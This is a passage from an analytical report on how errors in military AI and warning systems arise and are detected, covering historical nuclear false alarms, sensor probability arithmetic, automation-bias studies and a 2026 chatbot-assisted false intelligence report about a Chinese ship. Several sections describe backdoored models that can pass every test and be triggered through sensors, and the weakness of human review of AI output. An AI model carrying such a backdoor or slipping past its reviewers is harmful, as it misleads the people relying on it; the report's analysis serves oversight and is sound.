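The alert nevertheless continued until 2:58. The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference at 2:39 and raised it to a more senior level ten minutes later, after which an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Hart and Goldwater say that the officer did this to end the incident and make clear to everyone that there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous, because NORAD had already assessed the information as false at 2:40. On his timeline, NORAD gave the first all-clear after three minutes, but standing down took another 30 minutes.

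The false numbers came from a message that NORAD sent constantly to check its lines to the other posts. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and a faulty chip in the communications equipment randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what the other posts were receiving. The fault does not fully match any of the five classes. It is closest to a sensor error, because faulty hardware on the ground gave officers false input, but the sensors themselves worked.

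On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings returned. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. NORAD formally rejected the warning in less than four minutes, but SAC stayed on alert for 17 minutes.

The diagnosis was also imperfect. Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected 46-cent chip fail again in tests. Engineers later concluded that the chip was the cause, but Podvig points out that stray twos do not explain why displays showed six missiles on 6 June, or 9,000 during a brief false alarm on 28 May.

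NORAD removed the missile numbers from its test message and added a display of everything it was sending. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. The officer could see both sets of data on 3 June, but the instructions then were to alert the crews at any sign of attack.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. GAO later testified to Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions are defensible, because starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse, but SAC did it twice in four days in response to warnings of missiles that no sensor had detected.

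### September 1983: five missiles

The Soviet alarm was the only one of the three that began with a satellite. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a warning bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). Relations with the West were very tense. The satellite system reported one American missile and then four more, according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022). Petrov's job was to report attacks to his superiors, who would decide how to respond. He told them it was a false alarm.

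Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew the satellite system's weaknesses, because he spent most of his time fine-tuning its software. The Soviet Union had put the system into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

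This was a satellite-signal error. The satellite system is usually thought to have misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket motors. In most accounts, Petrov made his decision about five minutes after the first alarm, before radar could have ruled out an attack. These accounts rely heavily on interviews he gave years later, so the timing is less certain than for the American alarms. Some historians also doubt that a different report from Petrov would have led to a launch, because Soviet forces planned to absorb a first strike and then retaliate.

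Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles did not require a second sensor, but it works only when a false alarm shows few missiles. The simulated attack of November 1979 involved hundreds, so the same reasoning would not have identified it as false.

### Why a single alarm is weak evidence

Suppose a warning centre assesses its satellite data once an hour, or 8,760 times a year. Each assessment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a false alarm. The chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 per year, and the satellites detect 99% of attacks. The centre should then expect

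8,760 × 1/10,000 = 0.876 false alarms a year

and

1/1,000 × 0.99 = 0.00099 real ones.

The probability that an alarm signals a real attack is therefore

0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.876) ≈ 0.1%.

As with the launchers among 10,000 vehicles, most alarms are false because real cases are so rare.

Now add a radar that has the same error rates and fails independently of the satellites. Both give a false alarm in the same hour only

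8,760 × (1/10,000)² ≈ 0.000088 times a year,

while both detect a real attack 1/1,000 × 0.99² ≈ 0.00098 times a year. If both report an attack, the probability that it is real is

0.00098 / (0.00098 + 0.000088) ≈ 92%.

Requiring agreement has a small cost, because the chance of missing a real attack doubles from 1% to about 2%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real probability of an attack. The result also depends on what the officers already believe. If they think there is a 1% chance of an attack today, a single alarm from the same sensor raises the probability to about 80% instead of 0.1%. A false alarm is therefore much more convincing in a crisis, which is one reason Petrov's decision was hard.

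### When one fault affects both sensors

The 92% depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that 10% of false alarms affect both sensors at once. The centre should then expect about 0.0876 joint false alarms a year, and the probability that a joint alarm is real falls to

0.00098 / (0.00098 + 0.0876) ≈ 1%.

A common-mode error, the kind that misled every reviewer at Minab, can therefore remove almost all the benefit of a second sensor. Even if just one false alarm in 1,000 affected both sensors, an alarm from both would be real only about half the time.

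Two sensors that work on different physical principles can still share a fault if the same computer processes their data or the same line carries their reports. In 1979 and 1980, the officers could check direct sensor displays that bypassed the fault. If the simulated attack had also reached those displays, the satellite and radar data would have appeared to confirm each other.

Dual phenomenology also cannot help when both sensors correctly detect a missile and the mistake is about where it is going. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands as part of an exercise. One of them, GAO explains, at first seemed to be heading toward the United States, and officers held a senior-level conference about it. They needed a better calculation of the missile's path, because a second sensor would only have confirmed that the missile existed.

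If one AI model interprets both the infrared and the radar data, the model itself can cause a common-mode error. Even if the satellites and radars are independent, a flaw in the model can affect what it reports from both. For example, the model may have learned from simulations that a certain heat pattern always comes before a certain radar track. When it detects that pattern, it may then interpret an unclear radar echo as the expected missile. The officer would see two confirmations, even though the radar data alone might not have produced an alarm. A backdoor in the model could have the same effect if an attacker can trigger it through either sensor.

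Higher accuracy may not make up for shared errors. Suppose the shared model cuts each sensor's false alarms to a tenth, or 1 in 100,000 assessments, but 10% of the remaining false alarms affect both sensors. A joint alarm is then real about 10% of the time, compared with 92% for the less accurate but independent sensors. If the shared model's errors coincided only by chance, the figure would be more than 99%. Developers therefore need to know how often the model is wrong about both inputs at once, as well as how often it is wrong about each.

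### AI in American, Russian and Chinese warning systems

Governments keep most details of their warning systems secret. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), the former head of Project Maven, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications or formal decision procedures. But he expects AI to enter the communications systems over the next decade, and he considers it almost certain that AI will affect nuclear decisions indirectly, through intelligence, conventional sensors and other connected systems.

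The head of US Strategic Command told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decisions while keeping it subordinate to humans. He did not say whether this included missile warning. Hayes assumes that AI already supplements the American warning system but cites no specific application. AI would have an obvious use there because the workload can surge. A quiet shift at the main US satellite-warning base involves six to 20 missiles, but hundreds may fly in a single day during wars such as the one with Iran.

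There is very little public evidence about AI in Russian missile warning. The best-known Russian example of automation is Perimeter, a system developed in the 1980s to ensure retaliation if a strike killed the country's leaders. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would send firing orders to the missile force. Perimeter is older than modern AI and was built to pass on a launch order, so it is weak evidence of how Russia interprets warning data today.

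The Pentagon believes that China wants to be able to launch a counterstrike before incoming warheads explode. China has large warning radars and infrared satellites, so it has the equipment for dual phenomenology, in which two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. But Richter and Tom argue in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that it probably has no rule requiring this. Researchers connected to the Chinese military have published several studies on using machine learning to combine data from different sensors into a single verdict on a possible missile, which can make it hard to tell which sensor detected what. The researchers also emphasise speed and mostly propose technical solutions to false alarms.

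A 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation, and Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have such a system. They also acknowledge that outsiders cannot say with high confidence whether China requires two sensors to agree. Their evidence comes mainly from published research, which may not reflect the procedures in a command centre. For instance, a country could study data fusion for missile defence and keep a separate two-sensor rule for nuclear retaliation.

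Richter and Tom suggest that a separate assessment for each kind of sensor, possibly by separate algorithms, would point towards such a rule. Separate algorithms would also reduce the danger from a shared model, but they would still not be fully independent if developers trained them on the same simulated attacks.

### More time or false confidence?

Supporters of AI in missile warning argue that it could give leaders more time. Software can compare a new heat signature with thousands of earlier ones in seconds, and any time saved on analysis gives leaders longer to consult each other or wait for another sensor. Several Chinese analysts cited by Richter and Tom also expect AI to improve the data and help distinguish real attacks from false alarms. Shanahan accepts that better warning could be stabilising, but he thinks the risks outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions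 or reduces human involvement.

Software could have saved time during the June 1980 alarm. The officers suspected an error almost at once, but they took much longer to find out where the numbers came from and to end the alert. Even a program without AI could have traced each number to its source and shown that every false missile came through NORAD's message and none from a sensor.

No software can make radar confirm an attack before the missile comes into view. If AI produces a high-confidence assessment from satellite data several minutes earlier, leaders can use those minutes to wait for the radar, or they can treat the assessment as sufficient and act. Richter and Tom worry that time pressure may lead operators to rely on a high-confidence combined assessment instead of waiting for two separate ones. AI therefore gives leaders extra time only if procedures require them to wait for the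 radar.

Shanahan's main concern is false confidence. Leaders may not know that AI has influenced the information they receive, and automation bias is likely to be stronger under extreme stress. Pledges of human control over nuclear use do not solve this problem, because the person in control may still act on false information. Podvig makes a similar point about the 1980 false warning. The officers gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers even though their sensors showed no attack. If the display had been an assessment by a sophisticated AI system, a call to NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached its assessment.

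In June 1980, officers suspected an error because the missile counts kept changing and differed between command posts. AI software that combined all inputs into one plausible assessment could have hidden these contradictions. Designers can prevent this by showing the contradictions alongside the assessment, but a commander with five minutes may read only the assessment.

Podvig doubts that AI makes a fundamental difference. He thinks the design of the command system and the assumptions behind it matter more than the technology. SAC, for example, assumed that an attack could come at any moment, so it alerted its crews on 6 June even though everyone knew the system was producing false messages. AI would not have corrected that assumption, and developers could easily have built it into the software by weighting missed attacks far more heavily than false alarms.

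AI adds a testing problem. No country has data from a real nuclear missile attack, so developers must train their models on simulations, test launches and conventional missiles. They can count a model's false alarms on ordinary days, but they cannot check its calibration during an attack. A model trained on scenarios like the one on NORAD's screens in November 1979 would probably have classified that scenario, with high confidence, as a real attack.

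## Which errors can be detected, by whom and when?

Detecting an error depends largely on who has a second source of information and when they can consult it. Officers recognised the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 within minutes because they could check displays that the fault had not reached. The wrong entry for the Minab school survived for years because the people who reviewed the target relied on the same record. The table shows who can usually detect each class of error, and when.

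| Class of error | Before deployment | By the operator in use | By the organisation afterwards | By other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | Partly: tests find errors that occur in familiar conditions | Seldom, unless the operator can check the object some other way | Often, if the truth comes out and the records survive | Rarely: they see the effect, not the model's output |
| Tampered model | Sometimes, but no test rules out every backdoor | Rarely: it looks like an ordinary model error | Possibly, if investigators have the model and examples of the trigger | Rarely, except for the state that did the tampering |
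| Reference-data error | Often, by comparing entries with recent evidence | Seldom, without a source outside the database | Usually, if someone can examine the site | Partly: they may know what a building is, but not what the database lists |
| Sensor error | Faults mostly, new deceptions seldom | Often, with a different kind of sensor | Often, if raw recordings survive | Seldom, unless they caused it |
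| Satellite-signal error | Only weaknesses in the receiver or warning software | Jamming usually, careful spoofing often not | Often, by comparing independent recordings | Navigation interference often, false missile warnings rarely |

Testers can catch a model error if their test images resemble those the model gets wrong. The operator usually sees only a label and a confidence score, and the score can be high even when the label is wrong. A tampered model may pass every test, because in the worst case no feasible inspection can reveal a backdoor.

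A clerk who checks entries against a recent photograph can find many reference-data errors before anyone uses the data. But entries go out of date after deployment, so one check at the start is not enough. An operator who sees an entry only as a coloured outline on a map has little reason to doubt it.

A second sensor that works differently often reveals a sensor error during use. For example, an infrared camera can show that a launcher is an inflatable decoy. A jammed satellite-navigation receiver usually shows that it has lost its position, and outsiders can use aircraft broadcasts to map the interference. But a false detection by a missile-warning satellite is normally visible only to the country that operates it and any allies with access to its data.

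A state that deliberately causes an error by planting a backdoor, setting out decoys or broadcasting a false GPS signal knows about the error before its victim does, which is the reverse of the usual order. It also has a strong reason to keep the error secret.

### How quickly the truth arrives

People can miss false signals as well as model errors. A spoofer who shifts a ship's position by 15 metres at a time can stay below the alarm threshold, and the crew may notice nothing until the ship runs aground.

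Some model errors are easy to find because the correct answer soon becomes available. When tracking software predicts where an aircraft will be in four seconds, the next radar sweep measures the aircraft's position. Engineers can collect thousands of predictions in a day, compare each with the measured position, and see whether the errors grow in bad weather. With a model that estimates whether a building is a command post, they may never learn the correct answer.

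Acting on a prediction can also destroy the evidence of whether it was correct. If a maintenance model warns that a lorry's gearbox is about to fail, mechanics may replace the gearbox at once and never learn whether it would have failed. They can find out by taking the old gearbox apart, but an air strike may leave nothing to examine.

### What a clean test can prove

Testing is the main way to find model errors before anyone relies on the system, but even a perfect test result proves less than it seems to. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of p and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failure is

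(1 − p)ⁿ.

The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the *rule of three*, testers who see no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if one fails. Even a model that meets this standard could average up to one mistake a day if it examines 10,000 vehicles daily.

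It may be feasible to test an image classifier on 30,000 images, though someone has to establish the correct label for each one. A missile-defence system cannot be tested in that many live intercepts, and after ten without a failure, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 26%.

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, criticise the Pentagon's scale for rating how mature a technology is. The scale runs from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in operation. A model can reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They think that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases. Simulation can provide that many, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulated world, which may lack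 the mud and half-hidden vehicles of a real battlefield.

The trials also have to be independent. A 20-minute drone video at 25 frames per second contains 30,000 frames, but if it follows one lorry along one road, it is closer to one trial than to 30,000.

Distribution shift breaks the rule in another way. Say a model passes 30,000 trials on summer images, and its developers conclude that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases. In winter, snow covers 20% of the vehicles it sees, and it mislabels 5% of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least

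0.20 × 0.05 = 1%,

a hundred times the supposed upper bound. The statistics were correct for summer.

The rule is almost irrelevant to tampering, because the attacker chooses when the failure occurs. If one ordinary image in a million contains a backdoor's trigger, a test set of 30,000 such images has about a 3% chance of including it, but in battle the attacker can paint the trigger on every launcher.

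### How well do people catch a model's mistakes?

Militaries usually respond to the limits of testing by requiring a person to approve the output. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that such approval may not ensure human control (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that operators cannot reliably spot a model's confident mistakes in real time, but the experimental evidence is more mixed.

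The largest of these experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly obscured aircraft.

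In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. In the other rounds, they received no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Participants also switched more often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, and less often when they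 had done well during practice.

These percentages measure how often people changed their answers, not how often they made mistakes. A participant who switches after correct advice has used the adviser well. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, even though they had no time limit and could see the whole aircraft. Someone who is close to guessing has a good reason to take advice from a system that has supposedly been tested. The study therefore supports the claim that knowledge of AI affects reliance on it, but is weaker evidence of how often people rely on AI too much.

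A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), comes closer to measuring that. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

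The authors suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with practice scores of 77% correct against 52% for the comparison group, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after that group. The model adjusts for the practice scores but not for every other difference between cadets and members of an online survey panel.

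The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust far more common than excessive trust. This figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct first answer would then count as having rejected the advice. The analysis includes 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 trials with AI advice expected from 236 cadets, five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions.

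Other experiments have produced different results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. They reversed their identifications when a robot adviser disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found the opposite tendency. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap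 was especially large when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

These results need not contradict each other. Holbrook's participants had to identify people under uncertainty and may have treated the robot as a second observer. The Israeli participants had to approve a strike, and unease about killing civilians could make anyone more cautious about a machine's recommendation. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, one participant called the robot "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". An officer with this attitude might question a machine's advice on whether a strike is justified but still accept its identification of the building as a barracks.

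Reviewers can also distrust a system without being able to tell which of its recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who rejects a random 20% of recommendations will, on average, stop 20% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. The additional information that made Israeli participants more willing to approve strikes would also make a false recommendation more convincing if it came from an outdated database.

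It is also uncertain how far these findings apply in combat. Some press reports claimed that Israeli officers spent as little as 20 seconds approving targets from Lavender, a system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They also note that their experiment could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, for example when it misses a launcher.

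Better models may make reviewers less attentive. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, concluded that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Greater accuracy can still reduce the number of uncaught errors. If a model's error rate falls from 5% to 1% while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 50% to 20%, the rate of uncaught errors drops from 2.5% to 0.8%. But the reviewers then contribute much less, and a commander who still counts on them to catch half of the errors will overestimate the protection they provide.

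### When reviewers share the same false input

As at Minab, several reviewers may all miss an error because they share the same false input. Say that 70% of a system's wrong recommendations rest on false input that the reviewers also receive and cannot check. Each reviewer, working alone, catches 60% of the others. With k reviewers, the share of wrong recommendations that gets through is

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4ᵏ.

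The share of wrong recommendations that get through is 82% with one reviewer, about 75% with two and about 70% with five. Adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 70%. One reviewer with a new photograph who catches 60% of all wrong recommendations would let only 40% through. Additional reviewers can do harm if a commander treats five approvals as five independent pieces of evidence.

Reviewers can also influence each other. A reviewer who knows that three colleagues approved a target may look for reasons to agree. The aircraft experiments avoided this at the first step by asking participants for their own answer before showing them the advice. An analyst who labels a photograph before seeing the model's label also makes a separate judgement, and the military can count how often the two labels differ. Labelling takes longer than clicking "approve", so it may be practical only for a sample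 of targets or for those near civilians.

An analyst who has used a model may repeat its errors even when working without it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people classified items with the help of an AI that made systematic errors. After the researchers took the AI away, the participants kept making the same kind of error, and in one experiment the number of errors did not fall as they continued. The bias also spread to items that were evenly balanced between the two categories. Intelligence analysts with years of training may not respond in the same way, but the findings are a reason to include reviewers who have not spent months looking at the model's labels.

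### Reconstructing an error afterwards

After a suspected error, investigators can try to find where the false information entered. They need the exact input, the model's version, settings and output, what the operator's screen showed and what the operator did. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, recommends that every AI-assisted recommendation carry a timestamp, the model version, the confidence threshold and the supporting evidence. The threshold matters because, she reports, NATO members apply different ones, so two allies can act differently on the same score.

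With these records, investigators can rerun the case and change one element at a time. In the hypothetical case of the shed beside the railway, they would first run the same model on the same inputs to check that it still recommends a strike. They would then replace the entry "army depot" with "furniture warehouse". If the recommendation disappears, the database entry was necessary for the error. If it remains, they can try a different photograph of the same lorry, or run a trusted earlier version of the model on the original photograph. A difference between versions may indicate tampering, but a routine update could also cause it.

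The method's results are less clear when several errors reinforce each other, because correcting either the entry or the photograph alone might prevent the strike. With a language model, investigators also need the original answer, because the model may give a different one when asked again.

Such records are easily lost. A log that only links to a database entry won't show what the entry said before someone corrected it, so the system has to keep a copy of the entry as it was at the time. According to Kreps, Ukrainian developers updated Delta, the country's battlefield data system, within days while units were using it. Fast updates can fix errors quickly, but unless someone archives every version, the model that made a mistake may no longer exist a month later. Soldiers who use commercial AI tools without permission may leave no military record.

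Good records can correct witnesses' memories. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recorded data showed that it was climbing. Kreps attributes the shooting to operators who misread ambiguous signals under stress. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. Without the recordings, investigators would have had only the crew's account and might have looked for a fault in the radar.

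Logs record what the system and its users did, but not what was in the building they targeted. After a strike, the building may be rubble in territory that the attacker cannot enter. Large secondary explosions suggest that it held ammunition, but their absence proves little, since a command post may contain only desks and radios. Targets that the system failed to identify are even harder to count, because often nobody knows they were there.

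These gaps make error rates very uncertain. Suppose a military strikes 100 sites, learns the truth about 20 of them and finds two errors. It then knows only that between 2 and 82 of the 100 strikes were errors. It cannot infer an overall error rate of 10%, because the 20 sites are not a random sample. They may be the easiest to reach, or the ones where journalists found dead civilians.

If investigators treat the military's own labels as the truth, they can miss errors completely. A record marked "depot destroyed" confirms that the missile hit the building, but "depot" may come from the same false entry that led to the strike. A developer who retrains the model on such records would reinforce the mistake.

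Secrecy limits who can learn from an error. Militaries have good reasons to protect logs, which may reveal what their sensors can see or which communications they intercept. But secrecy can also prevent other units with the same software from hearing about a fault, and it leaves outsiders guessing at the cause. In April 2026, Küsters and Conradie wrote in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that Claude, the language model in Maven, had apparently identified the Minab school as a target. Later accounts from the inquiry point instead to the outdated database. A log of what Maven received and recommended could help settle how much Claude and the database each contributed, but the Pentagon has not released one.

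### Error or intent?

Another state can establish even less than an outside researcher, because it also has to consider that the attacker may be lying. It can recover missile fragments, measure a crater and track an aircraft by radar, but none of this shows what was on the attacker's screen. The UN mission's finding that the missiles hit their intended point at Minab does not show whether the operators knew that the building was a school.

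A statement that the strike was an accident is weak evidence, because a deliberate attacker can say the same. Suppose the other state considers error and intent equally likely. A state that made an error would admit it 90% of the time, and one that attacked on purpose would claim an error 80% of the time. After hearing the claim, the odds of an error are

1 × 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125,

or a probability of about 53%. The statement has hardly changed anything. The downing of Flight 655 shows how little an explanation may achieve: Iran's government called it deliberate, although the US investigation had recordings that supported a mistake.

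Releasing the logs would be stronger evidence, but the accused state would have to reveal how it finds targets, possibly to an enemy. The recipient would also have to trust that nobody had edited the logs. The accused state could hand over a model that makes the claimed mistake, but it may have trained that model after the strike. Even a real model error does not prove innocence, since a commander may have noticed the mistake and ordered the strike anyway.

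No instrument exists for AI comparable to the neutron detector used in nuclear arms inspections. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads, which produced a different pattern for each missile. Experts from both sides could check such a measurement against an agreed standard. Researchers are trying to explain neural networks by studying their internal calculations, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

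A pattern of events can still help states judge whether an attack was a mistake. If one missile hits a hospital, the others hit military bases, and the attacker stops firing as soon as someone protests, a mistake is more plausible than if the attacks continue. Shared software makes such patterns less reliable as evidence. If ten crews each have an independent 1% chance of misidentifying a neutral ship, the chance that all ten do so at once is 10⁻²⁰, so a government would reasonably suspect that they were ordered to attack. If all ten rely on the same model, the chance that they all make the mistake could be close to 1%, because one fault could affect them all, and a government might take this common-mode error for a coordinated attack.

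Other countries have the best chance of confirming an error when false navigation signals caused it. If a drone crosses a border while airliners nearby report GPS interference, other countries have evidence for the claim that it went off course by accident, though they cannot rule out that the drone's owner caused the interference as cover. Tampering with a model is much harder to confirm. A state may truthfully say that a third party altered its model, but the state itself holds the altered model and most of the evidence.

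The accused state may also not know why the strike happened. Its first statement may rest on the same faulty records that caused the strike, and a later correction can look like a change of story. Investigators may need months to reconstruct what happened, while the other government may have only hours to decide how to respond.

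## How can an undetected error contribute to a crisis?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to help produce the report, and officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September.

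### From a cargo list to a boarding party

According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, into a chatbot. The intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo.

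Before passing this conclusion on, the analyst used AI again to write it up in the format of an official intelligence report. This second use may have done as much harm as the first. A reader who sees an answer in a chat window knows where it came from and may doubt it, but in that format the same answer looks like the work of people who have already checked the sources.

The report circulated across the US military, which began planning to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the intelligence more closely and found that a chatbot had helped produce it. They called off the operation.

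Nobody has explained publicly why the officials took another look at the report. If a rule required it, the system worked, though very late. If one officer happened to find the report odd, the next false report may not be caught. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, it is also unknown which checks the report went through beforehand and whether the analyst knew that the chatbot's interpretation was wrong.

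### How much of the story is certain?

The account rests on unnamed sources. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four people told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and only two said that aircraft were airborne. The much-quoted remark that the false report "almost started a war" is one person's opinion.

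CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Without knowing the cargo, outsiders cannot tell what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have invented a detail, or it may have mistaken an ordinary industrial part for a nuclear one because the two have similar names. Either would be a model error if the manifest and the intercepts were accurate, which is also unconfirmed.

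News outlets disagree about who mixed the public and secret sources. Most say the chatbot did, but according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave it both. If the chatbot retrieved the signals intelligence itself, it must have had access to classified systems, which suggests it was a government tool. If the analyst pasted the material in, the chatbot could have been a commercial one, and the analyst may also have leaked secrets.

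Some of the coverage exaggerates the incident. TechRadar's headline says the ship was carrying nuclear arms, but CNN's sources described components. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* says the military nearly attacked the ship, while CNN's sources described a planned boarding.

Three senior Democratic senators want inspectors general to investigate this case and the Minab strike, and to find out whether there have been other serious failures that the public has not heard about. The material the senators released does not independently establish either failure, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that two members of the House later wrote to President Trump that the incident "could have easily precipitated a war with China". The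 senators' and representatives' letters both rely on press reports, so they are not additional evidence that the incident happened as CNN described.

### A false picture of the opponent

If US forces had boarded the ship, they would have done so deliberately but for a false reason. Researchers usually call the result *inadvertent escalation*, in which a state acts deliberately but misjudges how the other side will see it. Technical errors can also lead to *accidental escalation*, which starts with something nobody ordered, such as a stray missile.

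Any of the five classes of error can mislead a country about its opponent. A model may misread a manifest, a database may list a civilian port as a naval base, or a satellite may report missiles that don't exist. A third country that would benefit from a conflict between the two may also mislead one of them deliberately, by tampering with a model or forging a satellite image.

People can also reach false conclusions without AI. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the CIA concluded that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were better suited to artillery rockets, and later inquiries agreed with them. By then, the US government had cited the tubes in its case for war.

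Once a government believes a false report, it may misread the opponent's normal behaviour as confirmation. Suppose analysts think a ship is equally likely to be smuggling or innocent. Warships start following it, and it changes course. The analysts assume that 60% of smugglers would turn away but only 20% of innocent ships, so the odds of smuggling rise to

0.60 / 0.20 = 3 to 1,

or 75%. But an innocent captain with foreign warships behind him may well turn away too. If 50% of innocent ships would do so, the odds are only 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2 to 1, or about 55%. The analysts have mistaken a reaction to their own warships for evidence about the cargo.

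### Less time to check

AI can shorten the time needed to write a report or choose a target much more than the time needed to check whether a claim is true, because someone still has to call a port, order a photograph or read the original intercept. Reference-data errors and model errors are especially likely to go undetected when time is short, because finding them usually takes evidence from outside the system.

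Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI is increasing the pressure on analysts to produce and share intelligence quickly, and that younger analysts may trust the tools too readily. According to Ynetnews, US officials said there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before an operation.

US forces may not have needed to board the Chinese ship in a hurry. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, so a few hours of checking would probably not have let it escape, unless it was already close to a port where US forces could not follow. If it was far out at sea, the hurry came from the military's own procedures.

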